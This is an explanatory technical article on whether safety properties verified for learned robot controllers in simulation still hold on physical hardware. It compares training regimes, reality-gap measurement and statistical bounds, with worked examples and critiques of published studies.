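# Simulation and On-Hardware Training for Learned Robots: Do Verified Properties Transfer?

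## Three ways to train a robot, and what it means to verify one

A learned robot controller is a program, usually a neural network, that is trained to turn sensor readings into motor commands without an engineer writing out the rules. Much of the training takes place in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. An engineer can also use the simulator to check whether the controller will let the robot fall over or hit a person, in some cases with a mathematical proof. But the simulator only approximates the physical robot, and the controller may have been trained further since the check. Whether the result still applies despite these differences is an open problem in robotics, and the answer depends a good deal on how the robot learned.

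### Policy, plant and simulator

Roboticists call the learned controller a *policy*. Training adjusts the numbers inside its network, called *weights*, and two networks of the same shape with different weights are different policies. Control engineers call what they control the *plant*, which for a robot means its body, its sensors and its surroundings. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write the plant as a function that takes the current state (positions, speeds and so on), a command and some random disturbance, and returns the next state. The policy is a function that takes the state, or a sensor reading, and returns the next command. The policy and plant form a closed loop, in which every command affects what the sensors measure next.

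Many such policies come from *reinforcement learning*. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describe it as trial and error, in which the policy acts, a reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the algorithm looks for the policy that collects the largest total. This objective discourages dangerous actions only to the extent that the reward function penalizes them. Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without building an explicit model of the plant, as "none intrinsic", so designers have to add any guarantee they want.

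A *simulator* is a computed stand-in for the plant. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an approximation of how the real state evolves and how real sensors measure it, and calls the discrepancy between simulator and reality the *reality gap*. The gap has many sources. Most simulators model robot links as perfectly rigid, though real ones bend and vibrate under load. They reduce the contact between two surfaces to a few points and a simple friction law. They rarely model the battery, though a real motor's torque drops with the battery's voltage. Training makes such errors matter more, because optimisation favours any behaviour that scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of those errors.

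Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the *performance gap*, which is the difference between the expected reward that the same policy collects in simulation and on the real robot. A sufficiently robust policy can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. But a small performance gap is weak evidence of safety, because expected reward is an average over runs. A robot that does slightly better than predicted on ninety-nine runs and breaks somebody's wrist on the hundredth may show no performance gap.

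### Three training regimes

The three regimes differ in where the training experience comes from. In *simulation-only training*, the policy learns entirely in a simulator, often with the simulated physics varied at random from run to run (domain randomisation), and then runs on the robot with its weights unchanged. *Hybrid training* uses both simulated and physical experience. In *hardware-in-the-loop training*, all the experience comes from the physical robot.

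Tang and colleagues sort the literature in nearly the same way, under the names zero-shot sim-to-real, few-shot sim-to-real and no simulator. Their few-shot class, however, covers only one of several hybrid designs, in which a policy is pre-trained in simulation and then given limited *fine-tuning* (further training) on the robot. Their no-simulator class includes policies that learn offline from recorded data, as well as those that learn while the robot moves.

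How common each regime is depends on the task. Of the 41 locomotion papers that Tang and colleagues classified, 36 went straight from simulator to robot (zero-shot), 3 fine-tuned on the robot and 2 used no simulator. For arms and hands on a fixed base, papers without a simulator outnumber the zero-shot ones. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason: simulators are fairly accurate for walking but much less so for tasks that involve a lot of contact or depend on vision. Locomotion researchers have continued to train in simulation first since the survey. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) finds this workflow in nearly all modern work and attributes it to the demands of training on hardware. A stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which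 on a physical two-legged robot would mean months of continuous operation, with wear, falls and human supervision.

Training a robot only on its own hardware is practical when failure has minor consequences. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a system for under $1,000 in which a robot works an Atari joystick while a camera records the screen. The robot learned six games on the hardware, in experiments that took around 145 hours in total and needed no human intervention. Javed and colleagues consider it a main advantage of this approach that the robot learns in the same environment where it is deployed. But most robots whose safety anyone wants to verify can't fail thousands of times without hurting something, as a joystick robot can.

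In the sequential form of hybrid training, engineers train a policy in simulation and use it as the starting point on the real system. *Sim and Real* (Di Castro Shashua, Di Castro and Mannor, 2021) described this as by far the most common approach. A study by As and colleagues examined it in more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a fast remote-controlled car. They found that plain fine-tuning can destroy what the policy learned in simulation. Part of their remedy is to keep earlier data, including simulated data, in the *replay buffer* as real data come in. The replay buffer is the store of past experience from which the algorithm draws its training examples, so a design that appears to have two separate stages may still train on a mixture of simulated and real data.

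Other designs mix simulated and real data from the start. Di Castro Shashua and colleagues keep a separate replay buffer for each environment and set two rates independently, how often the policy acts in each environment and how often it trains on data from each. Training can then use the scarce real samples more often than their share of the data would suggest. Their demonstration used two simulators, one a distorted copy of the other, to represent simulation and reality, with no physical robot. *Joint sim + real training*, a guide to the UniROS software framework for robot learning, describes a simpler scheme with a single shared buffer. Each episode runs either in the simulator or on the physical arm, and the learning update treats both alike.

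Hybrid training can also use imitation. In *HyperSim* (2026), the policy learns to copy demonstrations, and each training example comes from the simulated set with probability α and otherwise from the real set. Setting α to 1 gives simulation-only training, while the hybrid setting is just below 1 because real data are much scarcer. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) combines this kind of mixing with reinforcement learning in simulation to train vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot motions.

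One hybrid method divides the physical system between hardware and simulation, rather than dividing the training data. Büchler, Guist and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Table Tennis From Scratch using Muscular Robots*, trained a real arm with a simulated ball. The arm moves by air-pressure muscles, which are very hard to simulate, while the ball is easier. For each stroke, the computer replayed one of 100 recorded ball flights, copied the real arm's measured position into the simulation at every time step, and simulated the ball's motion only from the moment it touched the racket. After 15,676 strokes and about 14 hours of movement, the arm played real balls, hit 96% of 107 and returned about three quarters of them to the other side. Because the arm is real during training, the reality gap lies mostly in the ball's motion after contact, where the rebound formula assumes no spin.

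### The other meanings of "hardware-in-the-loop"

Engineers who develop cars, aircraft or power electronics use "hardware-in-the-loop" differently. In hardware-in-the-loop *simulation*, they test a real control computer by connecting it to a simulated plant, which sends it artificial sensor signals and responds to its commands. These tests usually involve no learning, whereas learning is the purpose of hardware-in-the-loop training, which uses a real plant.

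Robot-learning papers use "hardware-in-the-loop" even more loosely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) uses it for a validation step in which a real drone supplies the flight dynamics and a simulator supplies the depth images its camera would have seen. The policy completed all three tracks with a 100% success rate both in this test and in fully real flight, although its real lap times were 16 to 23% longer. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) calls a procedure "hardware-in-the-loop training", but the retraining takes place in a digital twin, a simulated copy updated from camera observations. The virtual robot runs one episode ahead, and the physical robot receives the joint commands only if the virtual one reached its goal without a collision. By the definitions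 above, this is closer to simulation training with a check before every episode. A claim that a policy "passed hardware-in-the-loop" therefore means little without knowing which parts were real and whether anything was learning.

### What a verified property claims

Properties come in two kinds, and the difference matters for transfer. A *network property* concerns the policy alone. It holds if the policy's outputs stay within given limits for a given set of inputs. For example, the commanded forward speed might have to be zero whenever the front distance sensor reads less than 20 centimetres. An engineer can in principle determine whether this holds from the network's weights, without knowing the robot's mass or the floor's friction.

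A *closed-loop property* is a statement about how the policy and plant behave together over time, such as that the robot never touches a wall. The braking rule helps with this but does not guarantee it, because a heavy robot on a wet floor may need 30 centimetres to stop, and a dirty sensor may read 50 centimetres when the wall is 10 away. People nearly always want closed-loop properties from a safe robot. Network properties are easier to check, and a reality gap cannot make them false because they do not depend on the plant, but it can make them irrelevant to whether the robot is safe.

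There are also two ways to establish a property. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that the property holds in every case covered by a stated model. *Statistical verification* uses sampled runs to bound the probability of a violation at a stated confidence level.

This distinction is about how we know a claim is true, and it is easy to confuse with how strong the claim is. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety requirements by strength. At the strongest level, the robot satisfies its constraints at every step. At the next, it satisfies them with at least a stated probability, and at the weakest, training only discourages violations, for instance with a penalty. A formal proof can establish a probabilistic claim if the model includes random disturbances with a known distribution. Sampling cannot establish the strongest claim, because no finite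 number of runs without a violation shows that a violation is impossible.

Brunke and colleagues also stress that safety guarantees come entirely from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. A proof that relies on an inaccurate simulator is therefore still valid for the simulated robot, but its guarantee may not hold for the physical robot, which is the one people need protection from.

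In statistical verification, N independent runs without a violation support the claim that the true violation rate is at most e with confidence 1 − (1 − e)^N. This is because, if the rate were above e, the chance of N clean runs would be below (1 − e)^N. Showing that the rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 clean runs, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. For 0.1% it takes 2,995, and for one in a million about three million, which is feasible in a fast parallel simulator but not on most physical robots. Even if the table-tennis arm had hit all of its 107 real balls, the result would have excluded only miss rates above 2.8% at the same confidence.

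This rule holds only if the runs are independent, all use the same weights, and have starting positions, surroundings and disturbances that follow the same distribution the robot will meet in use. Thirty-second runs give evidence only about thirty-second runs. The 95% describes the method and is not the probability that this particular robot is safe. An engineer who applied the 299-run test to many policies with true violation rates above 1% would wrongly pass fewer than one in twenty of them.

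### Two changes between the check and the robot

An engineer verifies a property for a policy with weights w acting on a plant model M. The deployed policy has weights w′ and acts on the physical plant P. The problem of transfer is whether the property verified for (w, M) also holds for (w′, P). P differs from M by the reality gap, and w′ differs from w by whatever fine-tuning changed.

| Training regime | Does the plant change after a check in simulation? | Do the weights change after it? |
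|---|---|---|
| Simulation-only | Yes, from M to P | No |
| Hybrid: simulation first, fine-tuning afterwards | Yes, from M to P | Yes, if the check came before the fine-tuning |
| Hybrid: simulated and real data mixed during training | Yes, from M to P | Only if training went on after the check |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | There is no simulated proof to transfer; a proof about the resulting policy would need a model M, and the change from M to P would return with it | Yes, for as long as the robot goes on learning |

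The last column depends on when the team verifies at least as much as on the training regime. If a team verifies after fine-tuning, w′ equals w and only the reality gap remains. But unverified weights then control the physical robot throughout fine-tuning. Brunke and colleagues ask for safety during learning as well as afterwards, partly because hardware failures are costly, and verifying only after fine-tuning gives no guarantee while the robot is learning.

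Hardware-in-the-loop training largely avoids the reality gap in the policy's performance, since the policy never depended on a simulator. The gap remains for a proof, because proving a closed-loop property requires equations for the plant, and those equations are a new M. The robot's own data can help to fit it. Statistical verification on the physical robot needs no model, but the team has to do all 299 runs, or 2,995, in real time.

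A plant with a single number for its state is enough to show that the two changes are separate problems. Let x be a robot's sideways deviation from the middle of a corridor, with walls at 1 and −1. In each time step the deviation becomes

x′ = ax + u,

where a sets how fast a deviation grows without correction and u is the steering command. The policy is u = −kx, so that k is its only weight. Substituting gives x′ = (a − k)x. The closed-loop property is that |x| never exceeds 1, wherever between the walls the robot starts. It holds exactly when |a − k| is at most 1, because each step then multiplies the deviation by a factor no larger than 1 in size. In the simulator a is 1.2, and training produced k = 0.3. The factor is 0.9, and the property holds.

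Suppose only the plant changes. The real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, and the real a is 1.35. With k still at 0.3, the factor is 1.05. A robot that starts at 0.5 drifts outwards by 5% a step and hits the wall on the fifteenth step.

A change in the weight can cause the same failure. Here the simulator is perfect and a really is 1.2, but fine-tuning has lowered k to 0.15, perhaps because the reward penalized steering effort. The factor is again 1.05, and the robot goes through the wall on the same step as before, even though there is no reality gap. The two cases would produce identical position logs and can be told apart only by the commands, which are half as large when k is 0.15.

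Neither of the easier checks would have caught this. The network property that the command never exceeds 0.3 in size while the robot is between the walls holds for the original policy and in both failures. Sampling would also miss the problem if the runs were short. From any start within 0.5 of the middle, a robot with a factor of 1.05 stays between the walls for 14 steps, so clean runs of that length, whether 299 or 299,000, would be no evidence about the fifteenth step.

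The two changes can also add up or offset each other. If the real a is 1.25 and k stays at 0.3, the factor is 0.95 and the property holds. If a is 1.2 and fine-tuning lowers k to 0.22, the factor is 0.98 and the property also holds. With both changes, the factor is 1.03, so a team that tested each change separately and found it harmless would still have an unsafe robot. On the slippery floor, where a is 1.35, fine-tuning that raises k to 0.45 brings the factor back to 0.9. The property then holds on the physical robot, although the original proof covered neither that floor nor that weight.

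## The case for verifying in simulation and then freezing the policy

There are two arguments for training and verifying a policy in simulation and then deploying it unchanged. First, a team that freezes the policy's weights after verification only has to worry about the reality gap. Second, a simulator can produce evidence that physical robots can't.

The situations that matter most for safety are rare or dangerous. Testers can't send a child running in front of a delivery robot 299 times, or repeatedly cut a drone's power beside a wall to measure its crash rate. A simulator can start every run in such an emergency, and it is also fast. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 8,192 copies of a simulated four-legged robot at once on a consumer graphics card and trained a walking policy on 250 million time steps in about eight minutes. At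 50 commands a second, a physical robot would have to walk nonstop for 58 days to gather as much experience.

Freezing the weights keeps old evidence useful. The sampling rule applies only if every run uses the same weights, so last month's clean hardware runs still count this month if nobody has retrained the policy. If a robot falls in use, engineers can load the same policy into the simulator and try to reproduce the fall. If the check in simulation finds a fault, they can retrain the policy and repeat the full check before running it on a real robot.

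All of this depends on the simulated plant resembling the real one closely enough. Engineers can train and verify the policy over many simulated plants, hoping that the real one is among them. They can also measure the simulator's error and verify the policy with that error added.

### Training over many simulated plants

In domain randomisation, an engineer chooses a range for each uncertain physical quantity, such as the robot's mass or the friction of the floor. Before each run, the simulator draws new values θ from those ranges, which gives a plant M_θ. The engineer trains a single policy to collect a high average reward over all the M_θ, so the policy gains little from a quirk that only a few of the plants share.

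Getting from there to a guarantee requires two premises. The property must hold for every M_θ in the range, and the physical plant P must behave like one of them. Simulation can provide evidence for the first premise but not for the second, which is a claim about the physical robot.

The corridor robot from the previous section, whose deviation x becomes (a − k)x at each step, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the engineer randomises a between 1.1 and 1.4. The robot stays between the walls on all these floors if k is within 1 of every a, which means between 0.4 and 2.1. The old policy, with k = 0.3, fails this test. A policy with k = 0.45 passes, but on a floor with a = 1.5, a − k is 1.05, so the robot drifts into the wall.

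A wider range would cover that floor, but the range can only be widened so far. If it is wider than 2, no value of k is within 1 of both ends, so no policy of this form can pass. Widening the range also doesn't help when the simulator lacks the relevant effect. Suppose a is 1.2, well inside the range, but each steering command takes effect one step late. A robot that starts at 0.9 with no earlier command pending moves to 1.08, past the wall, before its first correction takes effect. No fixed value of a in a simulator without delays reproduces this motion.

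Naik and colleagues tested randomisation on a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They trained two walking policies with randomised masses, limb lengths and centre of mass. For one, they also randomised the friction coefficient between 0.6 and 1.0, and for the other they fixed it at 1.0. On a wet vinyl sheet meant to imitate ice, the fixed-friction policy fell in three of ten trials and the randomised-friction policy in none. This fits the theory but is weak evidence. If the two policies were equally good and three of the twenty trials ended in a fall, all three would involve the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten. Ten trials without a fall rule out only fall rates above 26%, at 95% confidence. Naik and colleagues also don't report the wet vinyl's friction coefficient, so readers can't tell whether it was within the training range.

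Their second experiment had a larger effect. A policy trained without randomisation fell in nine of ten attempts to walk across the side of a slope, usually within a couple of seconds. The friction-randomised policy, which had also not been trained on slopes, fell in some attempts and succeeded in others. A policy trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees either got across or stopped halfway. Stopping is safe, but the engineers wanted the robot to cross, and they suspect that the policy learned to stop in simulation to avoid the penalty for falling.

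### Alternating training with verification

A policy trained with domain randomisation still needs checking. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (August 2026), Curcio, Cao and Caccamo combined training and checking in one procedure and applied it to two standard control problems. In the cart-pole problem, a cart on a rail has to hold a position while balancing a hinged pole. In the other, a quadrotor drone has to fly to a given point and hover there, and the policy sets the thrust of each rotor directly.

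The safety property is that the state stays within fixed limits for a run of finite length. The cart must stay within 0.35 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) of upright, with further limits on speed. The drone has similar limits on position, speed, tilt and rotation. The method is meant to enlarge the *operating region*, the set of starting states from which the policy keeps the system within these limits.

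1. An engineer approximates the plant with linear equations and computes a simple linear controller for them, together with an ellipsoid of starting states. From anywhere in the ellipsoid, the linear plant provably never breaks the limits. This proof ignores everything that the linear equations leave out. The ellipsoid becomes the first operating region.
2. A neural network trains on a set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state from the region and a sequence of disturbances. The training algorithm is an *evolution strategy*. It makes random changes to the weights, runs each altered network on the hardest scenarios, and shifts the weights towards the changes that scored well. The score is the reward minus a penalty for violations.
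3. When the network handles its whole training set without a violation, *statistical model checking* begins. The computer draws new scenarios at random from the region and runs the network on them. The network passes if enough runs in a row are clean to conclude, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios lead to failure. By the usual rule this takes 459 runs. A run also counts as a failure if its total reward falls too far below the worst reward seen on the training set.
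4. If any runs fail, their scenarios join the training set, training resumes, and the next check starts again from zero.
5. After a pass, the computer stretches the ellipsoid along one axis, then trains and checks again on the larger region. If it finds no network that passes, it goes back to the last one that did and stops stretching that axis. The procedure ends when it has given up on every axis.

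The method outputs a network and a region, with a bound that applies only to that network's exact weights. Curcio and colleagues note that the guarantee covers only the final policy that passes a new check, so the method assumes that nobody will retrain the network afterwards.

Repeated checking does weaken the 99% confidence somewhat. A bad network has at most a 1% chance of passing any one check, but the procedure runs many checks and keeps whatever passes. Over 100 checks, the chance that some bad network passes could be large. Requiring 99.99% confidence from each check keeps the total chance of a false pass over 100 checks below 1%. Each check then takes 917 clean runs instead of 459. The extra runs take very little compute in a simulator, which is a point in favour of this approach.

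In simulation the operating region grew by a factor of 6.14 for the cart-pole and 224.04 for the drone. If these are ratios of volume, which is what the method maximises, the drone's factor is larger because the drone has twelve state variables and the cart-pole has four. Both factors would then correspond to an average stretch of about 57% per axis.

Curcio and colleagues also trained four kinds of reinforcement-learning policy with domain randomisation. All of them failed the check, even though their rewards had levelled off at similar values. Even on the small starting regions, they broke the limits in 2.6% to 47.6% of scenarios. Testing a few hundred random starts revealed failures that a good average reward over randomised plants had hidden. The comparison is uneven, however, because the evolution strategy ran on 1,000 processor cores for 1.5 to 31.5 hours, while each baseline ran on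 a single core for about 4 to 10 hours.

The team then moved the networks to a physical cart-pole and drone without retraining. They tested two versions, one trained without noise and one trained with small random errors in its sensor readings and commands, and compared both with the linear controller from the start of the procedure. When the cart started 10, 20 or 28 centimetres off target, the noise-trained network settled in 58 to 85 steps, or 1.2 to 1.7 seconds. The noise-free network took 699 to 941 steps, and the linear controller took at least 953 of the 1,000 steps in the run. With a powerful fan blowing at the apparatus, the noise-trained network still settled within 86 steps. The drone flew between waypoints in an indoor cage. Its linear controller failed when the fan was on, and the noise-trained network had the lowest average tracking error with and without the fan.

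These are good results for policies that had never run on the real machines, but they do not establish a violation rate on hardware. Curcio and colleagues do not report the number of physical runs for most conditions. The cart started from three chosen positions rather than from random states across the region. The simulated disturbances did not include the fan, so the 1% bound did not cover it.

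One comparison by Curcio and colleagues counts against the inference from simulation to reality. They took the policies from the first stage of the procedure, which had passed the same statistical check on the small starting region, and tried them outside the training simulator. The noise-free cart-pole policy could not stabilise the pole. Both drone policies failed to complete the course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator that the drone's manufacturer had set up to match the real machine. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is a sign that a policy is ready to deploy. They may be right, but the later policies had also had more training, and the evidence comes from a handful of policies on two machines. The early policies do show that a policy can meet a 1% bound in simulation and still fail on a slightly different system. The paper leaves a tighter link between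 statistical verification and real-world guarantees to future work.

### Measuring the gap and adding it to the model

That link requires some data from the physical robot. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) proposed using hardware time to measure the simulator's error and doing the rest of the verification in simulation. The method doesn't need access to the controller's internals, so it suits a frozen neural network, although they tested parameterised controllers, which they do not describe as neural networks.

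Let M(x, u) be the model's prediction of the next state from state x under command u, and P(x, u) the state that the physical robot actually reaches. The error of one prediction is

e(x, u) = ‖P(x, u) − M(x, u)‖.

Nobody can try every state and command to find the largest value of e, so the team draws N pairs at random, brings the robot to each state, gives the command, and records the error. They call the largest recorded error Λ. They claim that, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new pair from the same distribution has an error above Λ with probability at most ε.

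The proof reuses the rule for clean runs. Let q be the threshold that separates the largest errors, a fraction ε of all errors, from the rest. If more than ε of all errors lie above Λ, then Λ and all N recorded errors must be below q, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^N.

The team then replaces the model with an enlarged one,

next state = M(x, u) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ Λ,

where d is a disturbance that can push the predicted state in any direction. With probability at least 1 − ε, the robot's true next state is among those that the enlarged model allows. Finally the team runs the controller on the enlarged model in many random scenarios, drawing each d uniformly from the allowed set, and bounds the failure rate in the usual way.

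Akella and colleagues tried this on a four-legged robot and on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers use remotely. They modeled both as a *unicycle*, which has only a position and a heading and follows commands for forward speed and turning rate exactly. On the Robotarium, 600 samples gave Λ = 0.198, which should exceed 99.5% of errors at 95% confidence. It did exceed 99.5% of the errors in the full set of 2,400 samples the team collected. For the quadruped, they took 100 samples, enough to bound 97% of errors at the same confidence.

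Next they looked for controllers that could reach a goal among obstacles within 200 time steps. The Robotarium scenarios also had three moving robots that the controller did not command. For each machine, the team tried at least ten sets of controllers until one passed at 99% with 95% confidence. The paper reports 300 simulated runs for this check in one place and 500 in another. Choosing from ten candidates raises the same worry as the repeated checks above, but 20,000 further simulated scenarios for each final controller confirmed the bound. On hardware, with no tuning, the Robotarium controller succeeded in all 40 random tests and the quadruped's in all 10. Taken alone, those tests rule out failure rates above 7% for the Robotarium controller and 26% for the quadruped's.

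Drawing d uniformly can make an unsafe controller look safe. In the corridor, suppose a is 1.2 in the model and 1.35 on the real floor, with k = 0.3. The one-step error is then 0.15|x|, and a team that samples the whole corridor will find Λ close to 0.15. On the enlarged model x′ = 0.9x + d, with d drawn uniformly between −0.15 and 0.15, the pushes to the left and right mostly cancel. Starting within 0.5 of the middle, fewer than one simulated run in 500 touches a wall within 100 steps, so the controller easily passes a 1% test. On the real floor the error always pushes outwards, and about 98% of runs from the same starting range hit a wall within 100 steps.

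The measured bound is correct in this example, but the team misused it. Checking against the worst d catches the problem, because from x = 1 the enlarged model allows 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05. With k = 0.45 the worst case is 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.9, and that controller is safe on the real floor. So a measured gap supports a guarantee if the policy stays safe under every disturbance of that size, which is a harder requirement than staying safe under random ones.

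### Bounds that vary with the state and the command

A loose bound on the gap between simulation and hardware makes worst-case checks overly conservative, and a single number for the whole gap is often loose. The Robotarium's figure of 0.198 combines errors in position and heading, so it can't be read directly as a distance. As a rough comparison, a robot at the model's top speed of 0.2 metres per second moves less than 0.007 metres in one step.

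An error bound that varies with the state can let the engineer prove stronger properties. Suppose the real a is 1.25, so that the error is 0.05|x|, and the engineer wants to show that the robot ends up within 0.1 of the middle. With the constant bound 0.05, the proof fails because the worst disturbance can hold the robot 0.5 from the middle forever. With the bound 0.05|x|, the deviation shrinks by at least 5% at each step, so the robot is within 0.1 of the middle after 45 steps from anywhere in the corridor.

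Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, introduced *simulation-gap functions* for this purpose. A gap function γ(x, u) gives a separate error bound for each pair of state x and command u. To find one, the computer covers the state space with a grid that puts every state within a distance ε of a grid point. At each grid point, and for each command on a finite list, it runs a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator for one step and records the difference. An optimiser then fits the lowest function it can that lies on or above all the recorded differences.

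To cover the states between grid points, the method assumes that the difference is *Lipschitz continuous* in the state, meaning that for some constant L, moving the state by a distance ε changes the difference by at most Lε. Adding Lε to the fitted function, plus a similar term for the function's own slope, gives a bound that holds everywhere. A finer grid tightens the bound. For a simulated pendulum, reducing ε from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the largest bound on the velocity error from 0.203 to 0.056.

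The controllers in this work guard against every next state in the interval that γ allows, which avoids the problem with random disturbances. In the Gazebo simulator, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot hit an obstacle when its controller relied on the simple model alone, but reached its target when the controller accounted for γ. On the pendulum, however, the safer controller could keep its guarantee only from a smaller set of starting states.

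Sangeerth and colleagues describe the guarantee as 100% correct, but it is only as reliable as their estimate of L, which comes from a finite set of simulator runs. Where the dynamics are discontinuous, as when a foot strikes the ground, a small change in the state can make a large difference to what happens next, and there may be no usable L. Neither the pendulum nor the TurtleBot tests this case, because both move smoothly.

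Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, later replaced the method's hand-chosen form of γ with a neural network and limited the network's slope during training. They still had to estimate L for the simulator's error. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half for a wheeled robot with just two state variables.

The 2024 method is also limited because it treats the simulator as deterministic, whereas detailed simulators add random sensor and motor errors. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, ran a controller built with the older gap function 1,000 times from one starting point in Gazebo, and it collided 44 times. Their new version repeats each grid measurement 1,000 times, averages the results, and adds a margin for the error of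 the average. They calculate the margin with Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only a bound on the variance. The resulting controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. Some of that improvement may simply come from more caution. The new bound on position errors is 0.112, compared with 0.063 in the earlier TurtleBot study, although the studies used different arenas and grids.

The stated guarantee of 95.95% is also weaker than it appears from those 1,000 runs. It covers the *expected* trajectory, which is the average over the simulator's randomness. That average path can be safe even if a few individual runs crash. It can also go straight through an obstacle that the robot always avoids, if the robot passes on the left half the time and on the right half the time.

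None of the three gap-function papers uses a physical robot. Each bounds the difference between a simple model and a better simulator, which it assumes is close to reality.

| Study | Where the bound holds | Main assumption | What the model is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akella and colleagues, 2022 | All but a share ε of the sampled states and commands | Independent samples from a fixed distribution | Physical wheeled robots and a physical quadruped |
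| Sangeerth and colleagues, 2024 | Every state, for a finite list of commands | Lipschitz error, with the constant estimated from data | PyBullet and Gazebo simulators |
| Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025 | Every state and command | Lipschitz error, with the constant estimated from data | PyBullet and Gazebo simulators |
| Sangeerth and colleagues, 2026 | The average next state, with a stated probability | Lipschitz averages and bounded variance | PyBullet and Gazebo simulators with random errors |

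### From one step to a whole run

The hardware measurements of Akella and colleagues bound the error of a single step, but a robot's safety depends on the whole run. Suppose the error exceeds Λ in at most 1% of steps. By the *union bound*, the chance of at least one such step in a run of 100 is at most the sum of the chances for the individual steps. That sum is 100 × 1%, or 100%, so the bound is uninformative. Even if the steps were independent, the chance could still be as high as 63%.

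To hold the whole run to 1% this way, the one-step rate has to be 0.01%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 29,956 samples in which the error never exceeds the bound. If the robot needs a minute to reach each new starting state and carry out the command, the test takes about three weeks of continuous operation. The one-step rates in the published experiments are much higher. On the Robotarium, the rate was 0.5% and runs lasted up to 200 steps, so the union bound reaches 100% for the longest runs. On the quadruped, with a rate of 3%, it reaches 100% after 34 steps.

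Most errors above Λ probably do no harm. But the argument for the guarantee relies on the real robot staying inside the enlarged model, and after one such error the robot may be in a state that no simulated run reached. The 50 clean hardware runs are separate evidence that the controllers work, because the one-step bound does not imply that the runs would be clean.

The bound also depends on how the situations were sampled. Akella and colleagues sent the robot to random positions and gave it random commands, whereas a deployed policy chooses its own commands and visits some places far more than others. Suppose a doorway has a metal sill that makes the wheels slip, and 0.5% of the random samples fall on it. The bound "at most 0.5% of errors exceed Λ" can hold even if every delivery run goes through the doorway and slips. The bound carries over only if the policy doesn't visit any kind of situation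 much more often than the random sampling did. If it visits some situations up to ten times as often, the 0.5% becomes 5%.

One reply is to use bounds that hold over the entire state space, such as the gap functions of 2024 and 2025. If the error is below γ(x, u) at every state and command, it is below γ at every step, however long the robot runs and whatever route the policy takes. There are then no failure probabilities to add up over the run. The stochastic version from 2026 loses part of this advantage, because its probability, which comes from Chebyshev's inequality, applies to each state and command separately, and a run passes through many of them.

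Such a bound is difficult to obtain for a real machine. The 2026 TurtleBot study gives a grid radius of 0.017, and covering that robot's three state variables at this radius takes at least 4.9 million grid points, each with 441 commands. Even in simulation, repeating every combination 1,000 times would take longer than the 8.7 hours of data collection that the paper reports, so the researchers presumably thinned the grid, perhaps by treating all parts of an empty floor as alike. Nobody could place a physical robot in that many states. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten points per axis would mean a thousand points for the TurtleBot and a trillion for the drone of Curcio and colleagues.

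Another reply is to treat a whole run as one sample. Earlier in 2022, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames compared simulated and real runs this way in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. They gave each run a safety score that is positive when the run meets its specification. If the simulated score is never below s, and the real score never differs from it by more than g, then the real score is never below s − g. There is no need to analyze separately how errors build up from step to step, because the score already includes their combined effect.

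The robot was a Unitree A1 quadruped with a conventional trotting controller. The specification required that, after a command for a new walking speed, the robot not overshoot by too much in the first half second and then stay close to the target speed for another second. An optimisation algorithm chose the speeds to test, concentrating on those where the gap might still be large. Across four environments, the gap g ranged from 0.105 in the laboratory to 0.127 on a stone ramp. The lowest score in the simulator was 0.014, a narrow pass. Subtracting the laboratory gap gives −0.091, which meant the real robot might fail. It did fail in its worst laboratory test, with a score of −0.045, and the measured gap is large enough to account for the difference from simulation.

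This bound applies to expected scores, so single runs can be worse, and it assumes a known limit on how abruptly the score can change with the commanded speed. It covers runs of a second and a half, with one number to choose per test. For a long task with many possible starting states, the search would require many more hardware runs.

With a frozen policy, the team can combine the two ideas. They let the policy carry out whole runs on the robot and record the largest one-step error in each. If Λ is the largest of these errors over 299 independent runs, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of further runs will exceed Λ at *any* step. For runs of 100 steps this takes 29,900 robot steps, about as many as the 29,956 separate samples, but the robot has to move to a new starting position only 299 times. The samples also come from the states and commands that the policy itself produces, so they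 include the doorway as often as the policy encounters it. If the policy then stays safe under every disturbance up to Λ in the enlarged model, at least 99% of real runs should be safe.

Those 299 runs would also test the property directly, but the model is still useful because the measured runs don't have to contain the hazard. A team can record them in an empty hall and add people and obstacles in simulation, provided that these additions don't lead the policy to states or commands that the measured runs never contained. This approach also requires the weights to stay fixed, since a retrained policy would visit different states and its errors would follow a different distribution.

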